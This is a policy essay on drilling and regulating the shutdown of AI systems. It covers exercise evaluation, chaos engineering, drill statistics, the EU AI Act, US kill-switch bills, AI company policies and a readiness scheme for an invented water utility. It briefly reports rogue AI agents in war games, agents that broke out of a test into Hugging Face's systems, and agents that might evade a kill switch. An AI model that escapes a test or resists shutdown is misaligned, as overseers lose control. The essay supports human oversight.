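In research on health emergencies, the evidence becomes thin once the question is specific. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, started with 353 search results and added 86 studies from a 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues. After full-text reading of 118, it kept 15. Many of the rest may have been good studies of something else, such as hospitals, since the review was about public health agencies. But even the 15 include work that relies heavily on what participants and organizers wrote afterwards. One study drew its lessons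 from 31 tabletop exercises, using participants' self-evaluations, debriefs and after-action reports, which are the organizers' written accounts of what happened.

Those are weak measures of readiness. The research on skill decay found that people are poor judges of their own competence. Participants who enjoyed an exercise will also probably rate it highly.

Researchers haven't settled how to evaluate an exercise either. Beerens and Tehler surveyed the literature in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* (2016) and hoped for more vigorous scientific debate that would produce sounder arguments about how to evaluate exercises in practice.

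Researchers can't easily tell which kinds of preparation predict a good response, partly because large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* reports that the United States had spent well over $20 billion since 2002 preparing for health emergencies, yet had plenty of anecdotes but little systematic data on which programmes worked.

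Some studies link exercises to the response in a real emergency. Countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa that had exercised together said this improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. But the countries were judging themselves, and governments that hold joint exercises may be better prepared anyway. Participants also rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is one of the main reasons for holding them.

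### Plans that mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke examines plans for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear attack, and argues that many had no chance of working. Clarke calls them "fantasy documents", which organizations keep because they serve as "symbols of control, order, and stability", both for the public and for the organizations themselves. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, describes the planning as often unrealistic and meant to reassure.

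Clarke returned to the subject during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press). BP's spill plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live there. Somebody had evidently copied the passage from an Arctic plan, and nobody who approved it had read it as something they might have to use.

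A company's promise to switch to manual operation, even if sincere, could easily be a fantasy document if it is untested, reassuring people without evidence that the switch would work. A tabletop exercise can reassure people in the same way if the organizer writes a scenario that the plan can handle and ends the exercise when participants find the right page of the plan.

People have survived disasters by doing what they rehearsed, so the critique goes too far if it implies that preparation is mostly for show. When the tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011, pupils at two schools near the sea in Unosumai, a district of Kamaishi, ran to higher ground as they had practised. They kept climbing when the first refuge looked unsafe, and the pupils who fled together survived. At Okawa primary school, further down the coast, the emergency manual told staff to take the children to a vacant lot or park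 but didn't say which. The teachers kept them in the playground for most of the 50 minutes or so before the water came, and 74 pupils died.

A comparison of two places is weak evidence, and the terrain around them also differed. But the manual at Okawa closely matched what Clarke describes, and the pupils at Unosumai had something better than a manual.

Adults in Unosumai had also held tsunami drills, but at a community centre on low ground, because the official refuge was a hard climb for older people. When the tsunami came, many of them fled to the centre as they had practised, and well over 100 people are thought to have died. Similarly, a utility that ends every shutdown drill by phoning the provider, because that is convenient, trains its night shift to depend on that call.

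### Lessons that nobody acts on

An exercise can reveal a fault that the organization then fails to fix. In May 2016 the emergency services in Greater Manchester rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack. The police officer in charge of the first stage had too much to do and was slow to bring in the other services. A year later a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The officer on duty was also overwhelmed and didn't tell the fire and ambulance services that police had declared a terrorist attack under their joint plan. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. The public inquiry found that the exercise had exposed the problem and the police had not fixed it.

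Writing the lesson down may even make this worse, because people may then feel that somebody has dealt with it. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends Clarke's idea to the reports written after real disasters. Birkland argues that organizations often produce these reports to prove that an authority has "done something", and that it is hard to test afterwards whether anyone learned.

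The North American power industry at least practises its emergency plans regularly, in a security exercise called GridEx that takes place every two years. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that GridEx VIII ran on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise for executives the next day, and that more than 370 organizations took part, 48 percent more than in 2023. Participants responded to simulated attacks while the real grid ran normally. According to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026), the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats.

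NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026, along with improvements it wants to make for GridEx IX in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Growing participation shows that companies value the exercise, but a better measure would be how many recommendations they carry out before the next one. Some companies had already begun applying the lessons when Manny Cancel, who led the industry's information-sharing centre, told reporters after the 2023 exercise that lessons are of no use "if we don’t put them into practice", as Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII’s security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reported.

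The water utility can do this on a small scale. Each fault found in a drill needs a named person responsible for fixing it and a deadline, and the next drill should start by repeating the step that failed.

### Exercises about AI

In June 2024, the US government held a four-hour AI tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 AI experts from government and companies. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) described it as the government's first. CISA said that the exercise simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, and that participants worked through how their organizations would share information and respond together. The exercise contributed to a playbook that CISA published in January 2025. The playbook tells companies how to share information about AI security incidents voluntarily,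 which may help them notice a problem but doesn't give night-shift staff practice in stopping a system.

Later exercises came closer to the subject of shutdown. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* workshop in Washington gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control of an AI system. That spring, the research organization RAND also held the first of four runs of a two-hour game about rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the game in detail.

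The players acted as the president's top security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents were behind it, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down the machines that might be infected. They thought the government's ability to do this was poor. They didn't know which systems they could turn off individually, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible at all. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but didn't have one, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, because an attacker might control any software switch.

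They also struggled to choose a response because they were unsure who was behind the attack. If it was China, they thought the United States should prepare for war. If it was rogue AI, the United States needed China's help to lock down networks quickly, and could hardly get it while preparing to fight China. But some measures made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

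Four discussions can't establish how well the government would perform. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, and what they said about shutdown was opinion. The game is more convincing as a way to find gaps. If senior people ask for a list and nobody can name one, the gap is probably real, and finding it doesn't require switching anything off.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report similar findings from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional, government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also depended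 on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. When the game introduced a rival model with published weights, the government lost most of its leverage because pressuring one company was no longer enough.

In April 2026 the US Army and technology companies ran a tabletop exercise in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). They were looking for AI tools to help the defenders, not practicing how to switch AI off.

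AI companies hold exercises of their own. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI said its teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios. Much of the planning Curi describes concerns Congress and public anger. Companies need to think about those things, but they come after the outage itself, which is what a waterworks would care about.

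People in these exercises talked about switching AI off, but no published account describes anyone switching off a live system. The best evidence about a live shutdown still comes from Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, which tested the provider but very few customers' fallbacks.

### Breaking live software on purpose

Some software companies switch off live systems to see what happens. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems. It later added exercises that simulate the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in September 2015, Netflix moved its customers to other regions, as it had practised, and suffered only a brief disruption.

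Engineers call this chaos engineering, but a good test is quite orderly:

1. Choose a measurement that shows the service is healthy, such as how many films people start each second.
2. Predict what will happen to it when a particular part fails.
3. Make that part fail for a small share of users, with a quick way to undo it.
4. Stop at once if the measurement leaves its normal range.
5. Fix what broke, then repeat the test on a larger scale.

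Tests such as Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers, mostly show whether software can recover by itself. If nobody notices the shutdown, the test has succeeded, but nobody has practised responding to a failure. Google's disaster tests, which began in 2006, also cover people. In some, Google has treated the staff at its headquarters as unreachable to find out whether everyone else can cope without them. A utility could run a similar test by treating the one engineer who understands the harness as unreachable.

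Facebook's 2021 outage shows both the value and the limit of such tests. The company had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Its engineers said the drills helped them bring everything back without overloading the systems. But the company had never simulated losing the network that joins all its data centres, which is what happened in the outage.

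The water utility could use the method by giving staff control of one pump for an hour with the tanks full, then all the pumps for an afternoon, and then for a night. It would have to move more slowly than Netflix because losing water is more serious than a film failing to load.

### What ten successful drills prove

Even if the night shift has stopped the AI and taken over the pumps in all ten drills, its failure rate could still be rather high.

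If each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

A team that fails 25.9 percent of its drills would still get through ten without a failure about once in 20 tries, so a perfect record over ten drills can't rule out a failure rate that high.

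| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one drill every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10 months |
| 10 | 26% | 20 months |
| 20 | 14% | Over 3 years |
| 59 | Just under 5% | Nearly 10 years |
| 299 | Just under 1% | About 50 years |

The 26 percent is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be much lower. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance that the next attempt fails at one in 12, or about 8 percent.

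The calculation also generously assumes that every drill has the same chance of failure and doesn't affect the others, although practice should improve later attempts and a software update can make them worse. It also assumes that someone decided beforehand what counts as a failure and counted every one, and, most importantly, that the drills resemble the emergency.

The utility could collect results faster by pooling them across teams. Ten pairs of night workers doing six drills each would complete 60 in a year. But 60 successes would only put an upper bound on the average failure rate, and one pair could be much worse than the rest. A pair that fails 30 percent of the time has about one chance in eight of passing all six drills.

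Managers would be wrong to demand a perfect record. A very good team that fails only 2 percent of the time has just a 30 percent chance of 59 successes in a row, and a single failure raises the number of drills needed to show a failure rate below 5 percent from 59 to 93. If one failure adds that many drills, people will make the drills easier, or decide that a bad one was only a rehearsal and doesn't count. The utility would learn more from harder drills that staff sometimes fail, as long as it fixes what went wrong.

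### When the drill does the damage

Live drills can also hurt people. In February 2013 the crew of the cruise ship *Thomson Majesty* practised launching a lifeboat while in port in the Canary Islands. As they hoisted the boat back up, a wire snapped and the boat fell into the water with eight crew members inside, killing five of them.

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a fallback, which was to power the cooling pumps from a slowing turbine until the emergency generators started. Staff disconnected the emergency cooling system for the test and later blocked other protections. The regional grid controller had asked them to wait because Kyiv needed electricity, so the work fell to a night shift that had little time to prepare. The reactor's design made it dangerous in ways the staff didn't fully know about, and the test put it in a state where those dangers took effect.

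Waterworks staff can make the same kinds of mistake, although nothing there can explode like that. They might turn off the low-water trip so that it doesn't interrupt the drill, or go ahead with a delayed drill even though a different shift is on duty and the tanks are half empty.

A rough calculation shows how much risk a drill is worth. Suppose the AI fails seriously once every five years, and six drills a year raise the staff's chance of rescuing the service from 50 to 90 percent. The drills then prevent

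*0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 dry nights a year*

Divided among six drills, that is about 0.013, so the drills do more good than harm if each has less than about a 1.3 percent chance of leaving the city without water. The risk should be far lower with the tanks full, the trip on and an experienced operator ready to call off the drill. At a hospital that would have to delay treatment during a drill, the harm might outweigh the good, and it would be better to start with a simulator.

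Staff also need a way to tell when a real emergency happens during a drill. On 11 September 2001, the US air defence command was running a large exercise when a controller phoned to report a hijacked aircraft and was asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more people were on duty. The utility should still agree on a phrase that means the problem is real, in case a main bursts while the night shift is practising.

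## What the law requires and what organizations have in place

Few organizations seem to rehearse shutting down their AI systems. The best survey on this comes from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity and similar fields. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56 percent did not know, 32 percent said within an hour and 7 percent said longer. Only 12 percent said their organization has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tests it regularly.

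Many of those who said "within an hour" were probably guessing. If ISACA asked everyone both questions, at most 12 percent of respondents gave that answer and also reported a regularly tested process. So at least 20 percent of all respondents, or five in eight of those who said "within an hour", expected to stop an AI that quickly but did not report a regularly tested way of doing it.

### What a poll of individuals can show

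ISACA surveyed individual professionals, so the 56 percent who answered "don't know" can't be read as the share of organizations that are unprepared. If every organization employed five such professionals and exactly one of them knew how long a halt would take, 80 percent of respondents would answer "don't know", even though every organization had somebody who knew. Such an organization could still have trouble if that person were unavailable when the system had to be halted.

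The confident answers could mislead in the opposite direction. They are estimates, and research on skill decay found that people judge their own readiness poorly. "Tested regularly" might mean that staff switched off a live system or that a manager reread the document once a year. The question also does not distinguish an office chatbot, which anyone can close, from an AI that controls pumps.

The 3,400 respondents were not a random sample of organizations, and several may work for the same bank, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, under two percentage points, does not apply. ISACA also sells AI courses and credentials, which it advertises in the announcement of these results, so it benefits if employers feel unprepared.

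Even so, if shutdown tests were routine, far more than 12 percent of respondents should have reported one, because auditors and security staff are the people most likely to hear about such tests. ISACA also found that 20 percent didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. In response to a separate question, 20 percent said they didn't know how anyone oversees their organization's AI decisions.

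Tools for shutting down AI agents are becoming easier to buy. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the shutdown order works even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer would still have to decide when to use it and do the agent's work after the shutdown.

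### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other AI law discussed here to requiring a switch, a person authorized to use it and the skill to do so. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some uses in infrastructure, so that the people overseeing them can spot anomalies, override outputs and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

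Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the organization has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

This is much better than a rule that mentions only equipment, but neither article sets an interval for practice or requires anyone to demonstrate a shutdown. A utility could train its night shift once, when the AI arrives, and reasonably argue that it had complied. After two years without practice, those workers might still have their certificates but remember little about how to shut the AI down. Article 14 is also about bringing the AI to a safe halt, and the tanks can still run dry after an AI that controls the pumps has halted safely.

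The Act might not cover the pump AI. In water supply, the Act treats AI as high-risk only if it serves as a "safety component". The Act's preamble describes such components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. The invented utility's alarm agent may well fit that description. The pump AI, which schedules pumps cheaply, fits it less well, but a regulator could still count it as a safety component because the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

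These duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products, and explains that the EU wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. That is a fair reason, since "competence" is hard to audit without a standard. But the delay also gives utilities another 16 months in which they can install AI and let manual skills lapse without breaking this law. Systems already in service when the duties begin are also generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

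### Voluntary rules in the United States

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for any organization that builds or uses AI. It recommends mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and says staff should understand who is responsible for using them. It also recommends that organizations define and assess their operators' proficiency with the system.

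The framework covers the means of shutting a system down, the person responsible for doing it and, in general terms, the skill that person needs. It is voluntary, and organizations that adopt it can decide for themselves what "proficient" means. The December 2025 guidance for infrastructure companies is also voluntary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

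Those standards could matter a great deal for shutdown, depending on whether they require a timed drill or only a written procedure. An outside auditor could watch a drill, but would only read a written procedure and report that it exists. Either way, the accord puts no duty on a waterworks that buys products from the six signatories, which are AI and chip companies.

### California and Congress

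In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and to report such incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

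In Congress, the most detailed proposal is the bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop a model from producing outputs;
- end all users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
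- shut the system down.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer these systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The Department of Homeland Security could then order it to take any of the four actions. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify that it had done so.

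That last duty is useful because confirmation is the part of a shutdown that people most easily skip. But the bill doesn't mention drills, training or a named person on duty. It also lets a company avoid a penalty for a technical defect if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, but a company whose switch failed in a real emergency might also escape a penalty for the failure if it repaired the switch within those 30 days.

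The water utility would have no duties under the bill because it sells no AI. Its only direct benefit would be the right to be notified of an order, and the notice might arrive after the AI had been shut off.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, and in January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The original version of a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections.

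Representative Thomas Kean introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. According to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch. It too regulates equipment and applies to developers.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is meant to let businesses and federal agencies see dangerous AI agents in their own networks and stop them. Gottheimer argues in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that most organizations can't reliably tell how many unauthorized agents they have, who built them or what they can reach. If that is right, many organizations would fail to notice a misbehaving agent, even if they had a way to shut it down. Senator Mark Warner has proposed independent bodies to vet the companies that sell agents, according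 to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such a body could ask whether customers can stop the product.

### Objections to a government kill switch

Critics of these bills mostly object to the power to order a shutdown, and say less about the duty to be able to carry one out. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what would be shut down and when an order would be justified.

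Under the Lieu bill, the secretary of homeland security would decide whether to issue an order, acting through the director of CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill is much less precise about when an order is allowed. It requires a "covered incident", which includes ten deaths or $100 million in damage from behaviour that nobody intended, but also any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read broadly, that could include an agent that ignores an instruction to ask before deleting emails. The response must be proportionate, so officials could hardly justify switching off a whole model over deleted emails, but the bill leaves them to judge what is proportionate.

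Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over AI that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text allows an order only once a covered incident "has occurred". To act before a disaster they saw coming, officials would have to argue that the warning signs were themselves an incident.

The bill also might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that this one began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The sponsors could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they had broken into another company's systems. A court might agree, but an official who had to decide quickly would want a clearer rule.

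The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made a related complaint about the order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his argument that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. This argument supports a statute at least as well as it opposes one. Under the Lieu bill, a company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, and Congress would receive a report.

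These safeguards are slow compared with a shutdown. The order stays in force during an appeal, and the department has five days to answer. If it doesn't, the appeal counts as refused. A mistaken order could last a week before the company reached a court, and the utility would have to schedule its own pumps for that week, even though neither it nor its AI had done anything wrong.

Opponents also fear that a shutdown would do more damage than the AI. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a milder worry about whether businesses could keep running. The objection gets stronger as more services depend on a few models. The bill addresses it by making the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require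 graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version.

An office could often manage with an earlier version of the model. The water utility could do so only if the provider had tested that version on the utility's tanks and it didn't have the same fault. The provider can't supply night staff who know how to run the pumps. So people fear a harmful shutdown partly because fallbacks are missing. That fear would remain even if every kill-switch bill failed, because providers can suspend a model for their own reasons or have an outage.

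Officials might also be unable to make a company obey. DW notes that the law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-seeking private companies. The bill's maximum fine for breaching its emergency-order provisions is $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI, the smallest the bill covers, that is about 15 times its daily AI revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion, it is about 15 percent of daily AI revenue, which its managers might be willing to pay for a while. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed a more forceful method, in which AI chips would stop working without a valid licence. That would reduce the need for cooperation, but an intruder or a careless official could then disable everybody's chips at once.

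The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that relying on informal contact would be worse, because a developer who noticed a serious problem in another's system could take hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them. This is a strong point, given how long Piper Alpha's neighbours waited for a call. But it supports a staffed phone line and an agreed procedure at least as much as it supports a power to compel, since a government with that power would still need somebody at the company to answer at 3 am.

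### A field with binding duties

Financial regulators have already written rules of this kind for trading algorithms, which buy and sell without a person approving each order. A detailed EU regulation for investment firms, which has applied since January 2018, goes well beyond the AI Act, especially on what staff have to know.

| Question | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU rules on trading algorithms |
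|---|---|---|
| In force? | From December 2027 for most stand-alone systems | Since January 2018 |
| Is there a stop control? | A stop button or similar procedure | A "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| Who can use it? | Overseers with the necessary authority | Compliance staff can use it or can reach those who can at all times |
| Must staff stay skilled? | They need competence and training, with no interval | Continuous training, and regular evaluation of their skills |
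| Does anyone test the arrangements? | No test of the operator's staff | The firm tests its continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting algorithms down |
| Is there a fallback? | Providers may include backup or fail-safe plans | Another way to manage open orders and positions |
| How fast are warnings? | No figure | Within five seconds of the event |

Exchanges in the EU must also be able to cancel a firm's orders when the firm's own system can't and the firm asks them to. Knight Capital's staff could have benefited from a clear rule telling them to make such a request.

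American rules rely more on order limits and certification by executives. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. FINRA supervises American brokers under the SEC's oversight. Since 2017, it has required anyone mainly responsible for designing a trading algorithm, or for supervising that work day to day, to pass the same exam as traders. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed requiring kill switches for futures trading, but it dropped the plan in 2020.

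Neither system guarantees a good response. The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight's program malfunctioned, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators, whose rules derive from the EU's, fined the bank about £62 million. They found that the bank had no control that would have rejected the whole order, and that the trader could dismiss a window of warnings without reading them all.

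Citigroup's controls stopped more than half of a huge mistake, and a person stopped nearly all the rest. This was a better result than Knight's, but the two accidents had different causes, so comparing them can't establish that the rules made the difference. Firms and their supervisors hold much of the evidence on whether the firms' yearly tests are any good.

Trading is also an easier subject for such rules. Cancelling an unexecuted order puts the firm back roughly where it was, though it can't undo completed trades. Most stock markets close overnight, which gives staff time to test. A firm that stops trading usually hurts mainly itself and its clients, while a water utility has to keep serving the whole city. But the central requirement would transfer well. A regulator can require firms to keep staff skills current, evaluate those skills, and show it the results, even if people disagree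 about how dangerous AI is.

### What AI companies publish about emergency shutdown

The leading AI companies publish safety policies that focus on which dangerous abilities a model might have and which safeguards it needs before release. A company usually has days or weeks to make those decisions. Some of the policies also cover emergencies.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 promised internal procedures for several kinds of incident, including severe jailbreaks that might require the company to restrict access to a model. It also promised exercises to make sure the company was ready, and put one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy. xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework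 described temporarily shutting a system down completely if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. xAI also planned to assign an owner to each major risk.

These documents describe a shutdown switch, list some roles and include a commitment to hold drills. They don't give the results of any drill, such as how long staff took to stop a model, whether it took place at night or what went wrong. This doesn't show that the companies skip the drills. Results wouldn't normally appear in a policy document, and companies have good reason to keep some details from intruders, and perhaps from AI systems that might one day read them. But outsiders can't tell from these documents whether a company holds the drills it has committed to.

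A named role can also be the wrong one, since an executive who is responsible for a policy can't necessarily revoke a model's access at 3 am. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is more useful because it describes what on-call staff did, but it came out only after something had gone wrong.

Most of what the public knows about shutdowns at AI companies comes from real events, such as Anthropic's suspension of two models in June. A yearly drill, with the time it took made public, would show whether Anthropic could still act as fast after the staff who handled the June suspension had moved to other jobs.

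## What shutdown readiness would require

The way nuclear reactor operators in the United States keep their licences is a good starting point for a readiness scheme. Most of them will never face a serious accident, but every year each of them has to show that they could handle one. Their job is similar to that of the night shift at the invented water utility, because they mostly supervise a plant that runs steadily but may have to act quickly after years without a problem.

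### How reactor operators stay qualified

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator for a single plant, for up to six years. Under the federal regulations, which the eCFR publishes online, an operator has to:

- work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the job every quarter, or else spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming;
- complete a retraining programme in cycles of no more than 24 months, with a written exam in each cycle;
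- pass an operating test every year;
- practise a list of events, at the plant or on a simulator, including reactor shutdown and loss of electrical power every year and stuck control rods every two years;
- keep up with changes to the plant's design and procedures.

The list also includes a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, the item most similar to a misbehaving AI.

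In the operating test, crews handle simulated emergencies while examiners watch, and operators also perform set tasks individually. NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) tells inspectors to assess how a crew prioritizes, interprets and verifies alarms, and whether it acts in time "in the safe direction". Plants typically test their crews in different weeks, so they vary the tests to stop later crews from learning the content in advance. Anyone who fails must retrain and retake the test.

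The plants write and grade these tests themselves. Under an earlier rule, described in the Federal Register (1994), each operator also had to pass an exam run by the NRC during the six-year licence. Now the NRC mostly checks the plants' work. Its manual budgets 34 hours a year at a typical site for watching operators and collecting results, plus 96 hours every second year for a fuller inspection, an average of about 82 hours a year. That excludes most of the cost, which the plants bear by paying for the simulator, the instructors and the operators' time.

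If more than 20 percent of a plant's operators or crews fail, inspectors record a deficiency. At 40 percent, the NRC carries out an extra inspection. These limits rest on expert judgement and have worked well in practice, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (July 2025 edition).

Published pass rates are high, but they are mostly for people seeking their first licence. The NRC puts the rate for new reactor operators at around 90 percent or better in recent years. In fiscal year 2016, about 95 percent of operators and 94 percent of senior operators passed. NRC (1999) reports 258 evaluations of plants' retraining programmes between 1993 and 1998, all of them satisfactory. Every programme may have been good, but evaluations that no programme fails are little help in finding weak ones.

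The water utility could copy the yearly test, the individual results and the outside inspector. It would have to change the rule about recent shifts, because a night worker could easily work seven shifts a quarter without touching a pump. Only hours spent running the pumps without the AI should count.

### A scheme for the water utility

| Item | What the utility does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
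| Inventory | Lists every AI function, what it can command, who can stop it and what takes over | Judgement, though Facebook and Rogers discovered hidden dependencies only during their outages |
| Triggers | Installs a gauge, independent of both AI systems, that sounds an alarm when a tank is half full at night | Accidents show that people wait when they have no rule. The level is judgement |
| Named people | Puts two people on every shift who may each stop the AI without asking | Evidence from accidents, especially Piper Alpha |
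| Cut-off | Wires one switch to the pumps and another that restores the unsorted alarm list, and keeps a phone that doesn't need the internet | Evidence from the Facebook and Rogers outages |
| Fallback | Uses float switches to hold the tank levels until staff take over | Evidence from cyberattacks that people need something to fall back on. The choice of float switches is judgement |
| Drills | Has each worker practise the shutdown every two months and run the pumps for half a shift twice a year | Experiments show that skills fade within months. The intervals are judgement |
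| Results | Records times and mistakes on each worker's first attempt | Evidence that people judge their own skill poorly |
| Outside check | Invites someone from another utility to watch an unannounced test every year | Judgement, with reactor inspections as a precedent |

Nobody has tried the whole scheme and measured whether it prevents outages. Even the better-supported items come from different industries and might not work as well together.

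The inventory should include AI that the utility never approved, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. Their examples include staff using a public chatbot for troubleshooting. A night worker who relies on a chatbot to interpret alarms will lose that help when the internet link goes down, and the utility won't have planned for it. The inventory should also give the date when somebody last ran each function without AI, so that the manager can choose a function with no date for the next drill.

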